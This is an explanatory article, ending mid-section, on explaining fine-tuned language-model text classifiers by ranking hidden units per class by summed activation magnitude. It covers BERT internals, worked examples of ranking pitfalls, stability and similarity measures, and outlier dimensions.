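# Explaining a fine-tuned language model's classifications by ranking its hidden units for each class

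## How a fine-tuned language model classifies a text

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as business or sport for a news item, or spam or not spam for an email. Developers commonly build one by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text and training it further on labelled examples. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) associates this approach with medium-sized models of up to about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Far larger models can classify texts from written instructions alone, but they are slow and expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts their typical delay at half a second to five seconds per decision, compared with 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models, and their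 cost at up to 40 to 400 times as much.

A fine-tuned classifier returns a label and a score but no explanation. One way to explain its classifications that takes little compute is to run many texts of one class through the model, add up how strongly each of its internal numbers (its hidden units) activates, and keep the units with the largest totals as a signature of the class. How much this signature explains depends on what a hidden unit is and how it affects the label.

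### From words to one vector

A classifier fine-tuned from BERT, a language model released in 2018, might sort news items into two classes, business and sport. Given the item "The central bank raised interest rates on Thursday", BERT's tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Fragments don't always correspond to units of meaning. For example, a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). BERT's tokenizer also puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of the text.

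Each token then becomes a vector, which in the smaller version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. According to the paper that introduced the model, *BERT* (2018), this starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for the segment of the input it belongs to.

The vectors now pass through 12 layers. Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually abbreviated MLP for "multilayer perceptron", and each block adds its output to the running vector of each token. That running vector is the residual stream. In simplified form, following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one layer does this to a token's vector x:

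x_mid = x + Attention(x, vectors of the other tokens)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of the smaller BERT has 12 attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens by comparing a vector derived from one with a vector derived from the other. The softmax function turns a token's weights into positive shares that add up to one. The head then transforms the vectors of the attended tokens, averages them according to those shares, and adds the result to the token's own stream. In the news item, the vector for "bank" can take up information from "interest" and "rates", which distinguishes the lender from the side of a river. The MLP block, by contrast, processes each token's vector separately.

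BERT, like the original transformer, normalises the running vector after each block, so the vector is not quite a plain sum. Normalising subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. Newer models normalise the input to each block instead and leave the running sum unchanged.

The last layer outputs one vector per token, but the classifier needs a single vector for the whole text. BERT uses the vector at the CLS position. The CLS token has no meaning of its own, but BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the CLS vector can collect information from every word. Because this one vector must carry everything the classifier needs from the input, *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tests variants that also draw on other tokens and earlier layers.

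BERT is an encoder, a model in which each token can attend to the tokens both before and after it. In a decoder such as GPT-2, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the first token's vector contains no information about the rest of the text. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation describes the usual solution, which is to classify the text from the vector of the last token that is not padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equal in length.

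### From the vector to a class

The final step is a linear head. Write h for the vector that stands for the text and h_j for its j-th number. The head holds one weight w_cj for each pair of class c and coordinate j, plus one constant b_c per class, and computes

score_c = Σ_j w_cj h_j + b_c

where Σ_j means "sum over all j". Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score wins.

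A made-up example with three coordinates instead of 768 shows the arithmetic. Let the news item produce h = (0.9, −0.5, 0.2). Let the business weights be (1, −2, 1) with constant 0.1, and the sport weights (1, 1, −1) with constant 0. Then

business = 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.2

sport = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.2

The gap of 2.0 gives business a probability of about 88%. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. The first coordinate has the largest activation of the three, but it adds 0.9 to both the business and sport scores, so it doesn't affect the gap. The second coordinate has a smaller, negative activation and accounts for 1.5 of the 2.0.

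According to Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation, a "pooler" passes the final CLS vector through one more linear layer and then through tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Implementations such as Spark NLP's *bert_for_sequence_classification* put the linear head on this pooled vector. Anyone recording activations has to know this, because the h in the formula is then the pooler's output, and the weights w_cj do not apply directly to the CLS coordinates of the last layer.

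### Two things that share the name "hidden unit"

The coordinates of a layer's output vector are one kind of hidden unit. The smaller BERT has 768 of them per token after each layer. The other kind sits inside the MLP blocks. An MLP block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (3,072 in the smaller BERT), applies a nonlinear function g to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to 768. The numbers that come out of g are the activations of the MLP neurons. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for them and use "unit" or "dimension" for the numbers in any other vector. With n_u for the activation of neuron u, the block's output is

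MLP(x) = Σ_u n_u v_u

where v_u is a fixed vector belonging to neuron u. A neuron with activation 2 adds twice its vector to the residual stream, and a neuron at zero adds nothing. Across 12 layers the smaller BERT has 36,864 such neurons, each with a separate activation at every token. Many newer models use a gated version of the block, which multiplies two transformed copies of the input together, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note. In those models "the activation of a neuron" normally means the product.

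The two kinds of unit differ in how meaningful their axes are, which matters for ranking them one by one. An axis is the direction in the vector space that corresponds to a single coordinate. If nothing in the network depends on which axes it uses, then a single coordinate is arbitrary.

In an MLP, the function g acts on each neuron separately, so the choice of axes matters. Suppose g sets negative numbers to zero, and its input is (1, −1). The output is (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which g leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the neurons' axes before g and undoing the rotation afterwards therefore changes what the network computes. BERT uses a smooth function similar to the g in this example. Ferrando and colleagues conclude from this dependence on the axes that individual neurons are more likely to be independently meaningful.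 The same reasoning applies to the pooler's output, since tanh also acts on each coordinate separately.

No such function acts on the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argue in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every block takes its input from the stream and returns its output to it through matrices. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into all the matrices, and get a model with identical outputs but entirely different coordinates. For example, a rotation can turn a two-coordinate text vector from (3, 4) into (5, 0). If the head's weights rotate along with it, every class score stays the same, but the second coordinate drops from first to last in a ranking by size of activation.

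In practice, this theory holds only partly. Elhage and colleagues examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, the extremes disappeared and the values followed an ordinary bell curve. They also trained models with random rotations built into the stream, and these performed as well as the original, so transformers do not need special axes to work. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the update of each parameter separately and so treats the existing axes as special. A follow-up experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since a small model trained with plain gradient descent instead of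 Adam showed no special axes in the residual stream.

The best measurement so far of how special a model's own axes are comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They took pairs of independently trained models, matched each coordinate of one with the single best-correlated coordinate of the other, and checked the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a tiny difference that appeared in all 12 pairs. Choosing the best possible rotation raised the correlation far above both figures. They call the axes "partially canonical". *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account of when networks converge on the same units, had placed the special axes in the attention and MLP branches and warned that tests on residual or CLS coordinates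 would miss them. The measured effect is weak enough that the warning mostly stands, though such tests now seem able to detect a slight effect.

None of the 12 models that de Varda and colleagues tested was an encoder like BERT or a fine-tuned classifier, so their result may not apply to such models. Still, there seems to be a slight reason to treat the residual-stream coordinates in a ranking as natural parts of the model, and a stronger reason to treat MLP neurons that way.

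### What fine-tuning starts from and what it changes

Before BERT was fine-tuned on news categories, its developers hid 15% of the tokens in a corpus of about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia and trained the model to predict them. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning copies all the parameters from this training and adds a new head. For two classes, the head has 1,536 weights and two constants, compared with 110 million copied parameters.

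Training then adjusts all the weights, old and new, to raise the probability of the correct label. In *BERT*'s experiments, this took three passes over the labelled data, with small weight updates. The classifier's hidden units are therefore those of the original model with altered weights, and a unit ranked highly for a class may have responded to much the same texts before fine-tuning. The CLS vector is a partial exception. *BERT* warns that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, so much of what its coordinates reveal about business and sport probably comes from training on the labels.

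### One prediction or a whole class

Zhao and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which account for the model's output on one particular input, from global explanations, which describe how the model works overall. "Why did the item about the central bank come out as business?" calls for a local explanation, which might point to the words "interest rates" or to the second coordinate in the worked example. A per-class ranking is meant to answer a more general question, such as "How does this classifier treat business news?", by pooling activations over many texts. The result is global only in a limited sense, since it covers one class and only the texts that went into the total. It also doesn't explain individual classifications, because a unit can top the business ranking and still be inactive on the central bank story, which the model may have classified using other units.

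Even for a class as a whole, a unit's high rank can be interpreted in several ways, each needing different evidence. A unit is *active* for business if its activation is large in magnitude on business texts, which is all the summed total measures. It is *selective* if its activation differs between business and sport. A unit that averages 0.9 on both classes is active for business but does not distinguish it from sport.

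A unit *contributes* if its activation changes one class's score relative to the other's. A selective unit does not necessarily contribute. The first coordinate in the worked example could average 0.9 on business and 0.1 on sport and still add equally to both scores, because its two weights are equal. Units deeper in the network affect the score through a longer path that is harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues caution that a large activation shows presence but does not establish causal necessity, since a later layer may cancel it.

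Finally, a unit is *meaningful* here if a person can name what it responds to, such as "monetary policy", and the name still fits on new texts. A unit that responds to several unrelated things, such as monetary policy, football transfer fees and sentences that end in a weekday, is *polysemantic*. This can happen even with good axes, because an axis can be special to a model without representing any single thing, as de Varda and colleagues point out.

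## Computing a ranking of hidden units for each class

A per-class ranking takes a fine-tuned classifier, a set of labelled texts and one forward pass per text, meaning that the model processes the text once without any training. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect texts of each class, preferably ones that the model did not see during fine-tuning.
2. Run each text x through the classifier with its weights fixed.
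3. Record the activation h_j(x) of every unit j at one layer and one token position.
4. For every class c and unit j, add up the magnitudes: S_c(j) = Σ |h_j(x)|, where the sum runs over the texts x in class c.
5. Sort the units by S_c(j), largest first.
6. Keep the top k units as the class signature.

Taking the absolute value of h_j(x) removes its sign, so an activation of −2 adds as much to the total as an activation of 2. With two classes and the 768 coordinates of the smaller BERT, the computation needs only 1,536 running totals. Methods that trace the output back through the network require far more computation. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured two of these methods on a four-billion-parameter language model, and each added about 144 times the computation of the forward pass.

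No single paper seems to have introduced this procedure. The closest published method is the "max activation" ranking that *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) computes for fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. It ranks units by the average of |h_j| over a class, which gives the same order as the sum. Work on larger models tends to use such averages as a baseline for more elaborate methods. For example, *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) ranks the MLP neurons of models that process images and text by their mean activation magnitude on each task, and compares this with other ways of choosing the top 1%.

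Older rankings start from the differences between classes. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict labels from a model's activations, and ranked neurons by the probe's weights. The probe did distinctly better when they kept only the top neurons than when they kept only the bottom ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested several rankings in forward, reverse and random order, and concluded that all the rankings generally put informative neurons above uninformative ones. This supports rankings based on class differences, but a sum of magnitudes doesn't measure those differences.

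### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts texts into classes A and B, with 100 texts in each, and has only four units at the chosen layer. To keep the arithmetic simple, each unit takes the same value on every text of a class.

| Unit | Activation in A | Activation in B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 900 | 910 |
| u2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 200 | 200 |
| u3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 50 | 300 |
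| u4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 400 | 50 |

The ranking for A is u1, u4, u2, u3, and the ranking for B is u1, u3, u2, u4. With k = 2, the signatures are {u1, u4} and {u1, u3}.

u1 leads both rankings although its activation barely changes from one class to the other. u2 switches sign between the classes without exception, but it has the same total in both and enters neither signature. Units like u1 can easily arise in practice. BERT's normalisation also adds a learned constant to each coordinate, so a coordinate with a large constant will tend to have a large activation on any text at all.

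### Which texts and tokens enter the total

"The texts of class A" can mean the texts that people labelled A or the texts that the model classified as A. Using true labels ranks the units for the subject matter, including texts the model misclassifies, while using predicted labels ranks them for the model's output. Suppose the model puts 10 of the 100 A texts into class B, and its units take their class B values on those ten. With true labels, u4's total for A falls from 400 to 365 and u3's rises from 50 to 75, so their order stays the same. At this error rate, the choice of labels mostly affects units whose totals were already close.

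Another option is to use only the texts the model classifies correctly. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), which ranks training examples by their influence on a model, applies this restriction in its rank-based scores. The restriction removes some noise, but the resulting signature describes only the classifier's successes. Anyone trying to understand its mistakes should include the misclassified texts, probably as a separate group.

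Taking the mean instead of the sum divides all of a class's totals by the same number, so it can't change the order within the class. It does matter when comparing classes. If class B had 300 texts instead of 100, u2's total would be 600 for B and 200 for A, even though its activation has the same magnitude in both.

The example assumes one vector per text, such as the CLS vector. If the sum runs over all tokens instead, a 400-token article counts as much as twenty 20-token headlines, and the signature may mainly describe long articles. Averaging within each text first gives every text equal weight. The imbalance can be large. When Wang and colleagues recorded activations at every token that their model generated, 500 maths problems yielded 705,426 observations and 378 programming tasks yielded 98,560. A neuron that was equally active on both would have a total about seven times larger for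 maths. (They used averages, which avoids the problem.)

Some evidence favours using many tokens. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons for programming once from all generated tokens and once from only the first token of each answer. For each ranking, they set the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer to zero, skipping those that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text. Accuracy on the programming tasks fell from 82% to 3% with the all-token ranking and to 70% with the first-token ranking. They attribute the gap to the number of observations, but the first token of an answer may also be much the same whatever the task, and so carry little information about programming.

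This result probably doesn't carry over to the last layer of a BERT classifier. The classification head uses only the CLS vector, so almost all the terms in a sum over all tokens would have no effect on the label. In earlier layers, the other positions can affect the label, because attention can still move their information to CLS.

### Signs and scales

Summing the magnitudes of a unit's activations can give a different ranking from taking the magnitude of their sum. Suppose a fifth unit, u5, takes the value 5 on half of the A texts and −5 on the other half. Its sum of magnitudes is 500, which ranks it second for class A, but the magnitude of its sum is zero, which ranks it last. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* describes the same problem for averaged influence scores, where opposing values cancel and very large ones outweigh the rest. Neither total shows that u5 splits class A into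 two groups. Reporting the signed mean next to the mean magnitude would at least hint at this, since for u5 they are 0 and 5.

Ranking hidden units by magnitude discards their signs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested how much information the signs carry in four language models by setting every magnitude in the final hidden state to 1 and keeping only the signs. The models retained between 56% and 94% of their top-five accuracy in predicting the next token. Randomly permuting the signs reduced accuracy to zero. Using only the 800 coordinates with the largest magnitudes worked as well as using all of them, or better. The paper interprets these results to mean that magnitude indicates which coordinates matter and sign carries the content. If that also holds for classifiers, which the experiment did not cover, ranking by magnitude is a reasonable way to find important coordinates, but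 the resulting list leaves out most of what they encode.

For BERT's MLP neurons, an activation's sign makes little difference because their nonlinear function never outputs less than about −0.17, so every large activation is positive. Gated MLPs have no such lower limit, and Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that nearly half of the components behind a prediction in gated models had negative activations.

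A unit's scale is also partly arbitrary. In a gated MLP, doubling the weights that produce a neuron's ungated input and halving its output vector v_u leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it doubles the neuron's total and may move the neuron up the ranking.

Dividing each unit's activations by its standard deviation over all texts makes the problem worse in the worked example. The standard deviation of u1 is only 0.05, so its scaled activation in class A is 180, compared with about 2.3 for u4 and 1 for u2. Subtracting each unit's overall mean, without dividing, moves u1 to last place, with a deviation of 0.05, and u2 to first place, with a deviation of 2. If we subtract the mean and then divide by the standard deviation, all four units tie at 1, because each of them separates the classes perfectly in this noise-free example.

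Scaling can change what the ranking measures. If it subtracts each unit's mean, a high total indicates that the unit departs from its usual level on class A, rather than that it is very active there. This is closer to selectivity. A published method may also use scaling for something other than the ranking. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) divides each neuron's activation by ten times its standard deviation, but it ranks neurons by a statistic that compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Rescaling a neuron leaves that statistic unchanged, so the division can only affect the classifier that the method trains afterwards.

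### Layers, cut-offs and counts

Hidden units can be ranked separately in each layer. To explain a label, the natural choice is to rank the units in the vector that the classification head uses, since the head computes the class scores directly from it. Ranking all layers in a single list is risky because layers differ in scale. Wang and colleagues found that their neuron scores rose with depth, so late layers would have dominated a combined list. They ranked neurons within each layer instead and took the same number from each.

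Finding class information at some layer does not show that the classification happens there. *The Signs Were Always There* detected at least 98% of 175 concepts at every depth of its four models, using signs alone.

The choice of k has no principled answer either. One useful figure is the effective number of units in a ranking,

N_c = (Σ_j S_c(j))² / Σ_j S_c(j)²

If m units share the total equally and the rest are at zero, N_c equals m. In the worked example, N_c is 2.4 for class A and 2.2 for class B, so k = 2 gives a fair summary. If N_c were 300, a list of the top ten units would leave out most of the activity.

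Oskin applied a similar formula, after subtracting the median, to lists of the tokens that activate each MLP neuron in a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2. The typical neuron responded to about 115 of 512 candidate tokens, and the top eight accounted for only 18% of its response. Which token ranked just above the cut-off was close to random, so Oskin reports results for a range of k. This seems right for class signatures too.

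Performance on a task can also determine how many neurons to keep. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which searches a vision-language model for neurons that respond to emotions, tries five sizes from 32 to 512 neurons. It chooses the size whose neurons alone best predict the emotion on separate validation data, then keeps that size fixed. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) also discards the activation values. It identifies key neurons for each part of speech, then records only whether each of them is among the top neurons on new data. It trains a classifier to predict the next word's part of speech from these ones and zeros. This is a good test for an unordered signature because it checks whether membership in the list carries any information about the class.

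Other rankings count how often a unit fires and ignore how strongly. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) counts how often each MLP neuron's activation exceeds zero on sentences with a given label, then favors neurons that fire mostly on a few labels. *From Heads to Neurons* also uses a threshold of zero for its frequency baseline.

That threshold makes sense for MLP neurons, but it doesn't work for the magnitudes of residual-stream coordinates, which are almost never exactly zero. In the worked example, every unit would fire on every text and all four would tie. With a threshold of 1, u1, u2 and u4 tie for class A at 100 texts each, and u3 scores zero. Thresholds can also fail less visibly. Oskin placed one at the midpoint of a unit's possible range and found that it mostly recorded units as inactive, because they operated in the lowest seventh of that range. *FearCaut-Qwen*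 avoids fixed thresholds by counting how often a neuron is among the most strongly driven in its layer. In the worked example, counting the top two units for each text gives the original signatures again.

### Measuring how similar two rankings are

The usual measure for signatures without order is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of units in both signatures by the number in either:

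J(P, Q) = |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|

At k = 2, the signatures {u1, u4} and {u1, u3} share one unit out of three in total, so J = 1/3. The result depends heavily on k, so an overlap figure is nearly useless without it. At k = 1 both signatures are {u1} and J = 1. At k = 3 they share two of four units and J = 1/2, and at k = 4 both contain every unit and J = 1.

Some papers instead report the share of units that two signatures have in common. If two signatures of equal size share a fraction s of their units, their Jaccard overlap is J = s/(2 − s), so a share of 63% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.46. Either figure should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random signatures of 50 units out of 768 would share about three units, for a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.03.

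Wang and colleagues extended the measure to three sets of texts, namely maths problems, programming tasks and Wikipedia articles. They divided the number of neurons in all three top-1% lists by the number in at least one. The average over layers was 0.085 for MLP neurons and 0.264 for the output channels of attention heads. By chance, both would be practically zero. Although their ranking uses a more refined score than summed magnitude, some units apparently still rank highly on almost any text, much like u1.

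For complete rankings, Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions of each unit. If d_j is the difference between unit j's two ranks, n is the number of units and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_j d_j² / (n(n² − 1))

In the worked example, u1 and u2 have the same rank in both classes, and u3 and u4 each move by two places. The squared differences add up to 8, which gives ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. With 768 units, hundreds of mid-ranked units whose order hardly matters can largely determine ρ, so it should accompany the overlap of the top k.

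Spearman's footrule adds up the absolute differences in rank between two rankings, and it can be restricted to the top-ranked units. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses it to compare the eight highest-scoring neurons for 31 versions of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma. Two of the prompts had tied scores within the top eight, and breaking the ties differently changed one average only slightly, from 232.56 to 232.66. Rankings by count can have many more ties, so the tie-breaking rule can determine which units are included.

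### Testing whether a signature is stable

Before comparing two classes, one should check how consistent the ranking is within each class. A simple test is to randomly split a class's texts into two halves, rank the units on each half, and compute the overlap between the two signatures. Repeating this with other random splits shows how much the overlap varies.

In Oskin's version of this test, two independent samples of text each produced a top-eight list for the same neuron. The lists shared 64% of their entries when each sample had eight passages and 86% when each had 96. Oskin points out that two different methods can't be expected to agree more than one method agrees with itself. Similarly, a 60% overlap between the signatures for business and sport would mean little if signatures computed from two halves of the business texts overlapped by only 64%.

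Bootstrapping gives a figure for each unit. From the 100 texts of a class, draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all. Recompute the signature, and repeat the whole thing perhaps 1,000 times. A unit's inclusion rate is the share of these repetitions in which it enters the signature. (The same technique works for the learned features of sparse autoencoders.)

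With the constant activations of the worked example, u1 and u4 would enter class A's signature every time. Suppose instead that the magnitudes of u4 and u2 vary independently, with means of 4.0 and 3.8 and standard deviations of 2. The difference of 0.2 then has a standard error of about 0.28, so u4 ranks above u2 in only about three quarters of the repetitions. A list that simply included u4 would not show how close the two units were. If the data contain near-duplicates, such as the same agency report in several newspapers, each draw should take the whole group of duplicates together. Otherwise the inclusion rates will be too high.

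A signature can pass both tests even if it has nothing to do with the class, as shuffling the labels shows. Randomly relabeling the 200 texts of the worked example, with 100 texts per label, typically gives each class about 50 texts originally labeled A and 50 originally labeled B. Recomputing the ranking for such a class gives totals of 905 for u1, 200 for u2, 175 for u3 and 225 for u4. The top two units are u1 and u4, the same as in class A's original signature, and this happens in about 98% of shuffles. Finding these two units in A's signature is therefore no evidence that they have anything to do with A.

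The difference between a unit's two totals passes this test easily. u4's totals differ by 350 with the real labels, while the difference with shuffled labels averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 25.

A signature may also depend on random choices made during training, such as the head's starting weights and the order of the texts. One can check this by fine-tuning the classifier again with a new seed, the number that determines these choices, and comparing the signatures. If both runs start from the same pretrained model, unit 312 starts out the same in both, and the two versions will probably still correspond after fine-tuning. This doesn't apply to any layer that fine-tuning adds from scratch.

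Comparing unit numbers makes no sense for models that were pretrained separately, because the order of neurons in an MLP block is arbitrary. If neurons 5 and 900 are swapped, along with their incoming weights and output vectors, the block's output stays the same. Nothing makes similar neurons end up with the same numbers in two models with different random starting weights, so their signatures could have a Jaccard overlap near chance even if the models worked in the same way.

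One can try to match units across models by correlating their activations on the same texts, but the weak matches that de Varda and colleagues found suggest that many units have no real counterpart. Comparisons between seeds should also leave out failed runs. Oskin trained the same model from scratch with eight seeds, and three runs were clearly worse than the other five. Those three all scored higher on interpretability than any of the others because their internal representations had collapsed into fewer dimensions, which made them easier to predict.

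### Averaging activations or averaging ranks

A large total can come from steady activity or from a few extreme texts. Suppose unit p has a magnitude of 1 on nine texts and 51 on a tenth, and unit q has a magnitude of 4 on all ten. The totals are 60 and 40, so p ranks first. If we instead rank the two units on each text and average the ranks, q comes first with an average of 1.1, against 1.9 for p.

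Oskin's measurements indicate that this choice matters in real models. For each MLP neuron, Oskin placed 512 candidate tokens in the same position in various text passages and listed the eight that activated the neuron most, first by average activation and then by average rank. The two lists shared 63% of their entries, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. In models whose neurons have a maximum activation, the lists shared 75% to 79%. This fits the example of p and q, since a maximum limits how much one extreme passage can raise an average.

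Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since lists made the same way from small samples agree only 64% of the time. But noise is unlikely to be the main cause. Oskin also measured how well a neuron's weights predict its top eight tokens, and got 52.4% with averaged activations and 34.6% with averaged ranks. Five well-trained copies of the model differed by less than five points on the rank-based measure. Of the summary statistics Oskin tried, four that use magnitudes agreed with one another, while the one that uses order gave different results.

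These lists rank tokens for a neuron, whereas a class signature ranks units for a class, so the percentages may be quite different for signatures. Oskin's ranks also compare a neuron only with itself, so its scale doesn't matter. Ranking units within a text limits the influence of extreme texts, but it still compares units with one another, so units like u1 would come first on every text.

*FearCaut-Qwen* applies four selection methods and averages each neuron's normalised ranks across them, giving the worst possible rank to a neuron missing from a method's list. Averaging guards against the quirks of any one method, but it makes a high position in the combined list harder to interpret.

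*RACE* tries to build consistency into the score itself. It measures how far the vector that each MLP neuron adds points in the direction of the whole block's output. Suppose two neurons add (3, 4) and (3, −4). The block's output is (6, 0). Each neuron has added a vector of length 5, but only 3 of it points along the output, and the remaining parts cancel. *RACE* records 3 for each neuron, and in general these values add up to the length of the output. It then averages a neuron's values over all observations and subtracts a margin for uncertainty:

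score = average − t × standard error

where t is chosen to give a lower bound with 95% probability. Neurons with a negative average score zero.

The margin penalises inconsistency only lightly because the standard error shrinks as observations accumulate. With the 98,560 observations from programming tasks, it is about 1/314 of the standard deviation. The penalty therefore matters mainly for neurons whose standard deviation is dozens of times their average, which are nearly inactive except for rare, very large bursts. Wang and colleagues also tried a harsher version that divides the average by the standard deviation. It failed for MLP neurons, where setting the top-ranked 1% to zero left accuracy on programming tasks at 83%, no lower than before. They suggest that this version gave high ranks to neurons with weak fluctuations.

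With the standard score, setting the top 1% of neurons to zero cut accuracy from 82% to 3%. The plain average of the same values cut it to 6%, and average activation, the closest equivalent of summed magnitude, cut it to 11%. On maths problems with a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 86% to 57% with *RACE*, 74% with the plain average and 64% with average activation. Accounting for consistency helped in both cases, though average activation did surprisingly well for such a simple measure. This was partly because every method here skipped neurons that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text, a filter that an ordinary class signature lacks.

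## Units that are active and units that tell classes apart

Unit u1 led both rankings in the worked example because its activation was about 9 on every text, whatever the class. Real language models also have units like this, which researchers have described as outlier dimensions, rogue dimensions and massive activations. Some have activations large enough to top almost any ranking by summed magnitude.

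### Units that are large on almost any text

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for such units in the normalisation step that ends each BERT layer, which computes

y_j = γ_j x_j + β_j

where x_j is the normalised value of coordinate j, γ_j is a learned factor and β_j a learned constant. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if both γ_j and β_j were at least three standard deviations from the average coordinate's, in at least half of the layers. In the smaller BERT, only coordinates 308 and 381 qualify. On Wikipedia text, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates.

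These numbers apply to only one copy of the model. Google and Hugging Face both distribute a BERT of this size, and the two copies have their outliers in different positions. Anyone who finds unit 308 at the top of a signature should check which copy they are using before looking for a meaning in the unit.

The effect can be extreme. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports that unit 667 in the last layer of XLNet, a model of BERT's generation, has an average activation of 180, while the other 767 units average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. At these values, unit 667 would total about 18,000 over 100 texts and a typical unit about 60. The effective number of units, N_c, would be about 13, even though only one unit has an unusually large total.

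They also found that between one and five coordinates dominate cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are. In BERT's second-to-last layer, removing a single coordinate changed the similarities between tokens so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first token in the input. In a BERT classifier, the first token is always CLS, whose vector the head uses.

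Massive activations are a related but separate phenomenon. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define them as single values that exceed 100 and are at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a decoder, they occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. Neither coordinate was among the ten in this model that met an older definition of an outlier, which requires large values at many tokens.

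Sun and colleagues then replaced the massive activations with fixed numbers. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their own averages left it at 69%. The model depends on these values but hardly uses their variation from text to text. This is strong evidence that a very active unit can be useless for telling texts apart. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports something similar for Qwen3-4B, where the whole vector of the affected token keeps nearly the same direction across tasks and inputs. That model has no special start token, so a fixed starting vector can't explain the constant direction.

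The result also helps interpret what happened when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outliers in every layer of fine-tuned models. Scores fell on all nine evaluations, by 8.6 to 44.1 points, while disabling random pairs of coordinates lowered them by about one point at most. Zeroing a large, nearly constant value disturbs every later computation that relies on it, so these drops don't prove that the outliers hold the information about the classes. Disabling the same two coordinates before fine-tuning lowered scores by no more than 2.9 points, so the tasks don't require them.

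Massive activations affect a ranking only if it includes the tokens where they occur. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, and a GPT-2 classifier uses the last one, so they would affect a ranking that averages over all tokens but not one based only on the vectors that the head uses. A single value of 2,557, the figure for LLaMA2-7B, adds 6.4 to a unit's average over a 400-token article and 128 to its average over a 20-token headline. If one class consisted of articles and the other of headlines, this unit would rank first for both classes and also appear to distinguish them, but only because the texts differ in length.

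Outliers are also common in the last layer of newer models. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) defined an outlier as a coordinate whose median activation over 50,000 text fragments is among the largest 1% of all magnitudes in that layer. The eight models they examined had between 4 and 38 outliers each, out of several thousand coordinates. In most of the models, these units raise the scores of very common words such as "the". Zeroing the 38 outliers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its next-word accuracy from 50% to 32%, while zeroing 38 random coordinates barely changed it.

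Favouring common words makes sense for a model that predicts text, but has little to do with whether an item is business or sport. Zeroing the outliers had little effect in two of the eight models, and Timkey and van Schijndel found the same for the dominant coordinates in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The role of these units therefore varies between models, although they affect a ranking by magnitude in much the same way.

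### When an outlier does separate the classes

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) found in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* that deleting all the outliers before ranking the units can discard some of the best ones. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-class tasks, with four random seeds each. They defined outliers as coordinates whose variance was at least five times the average. The outliers present after pretraining generally persisted after fine-tuning.

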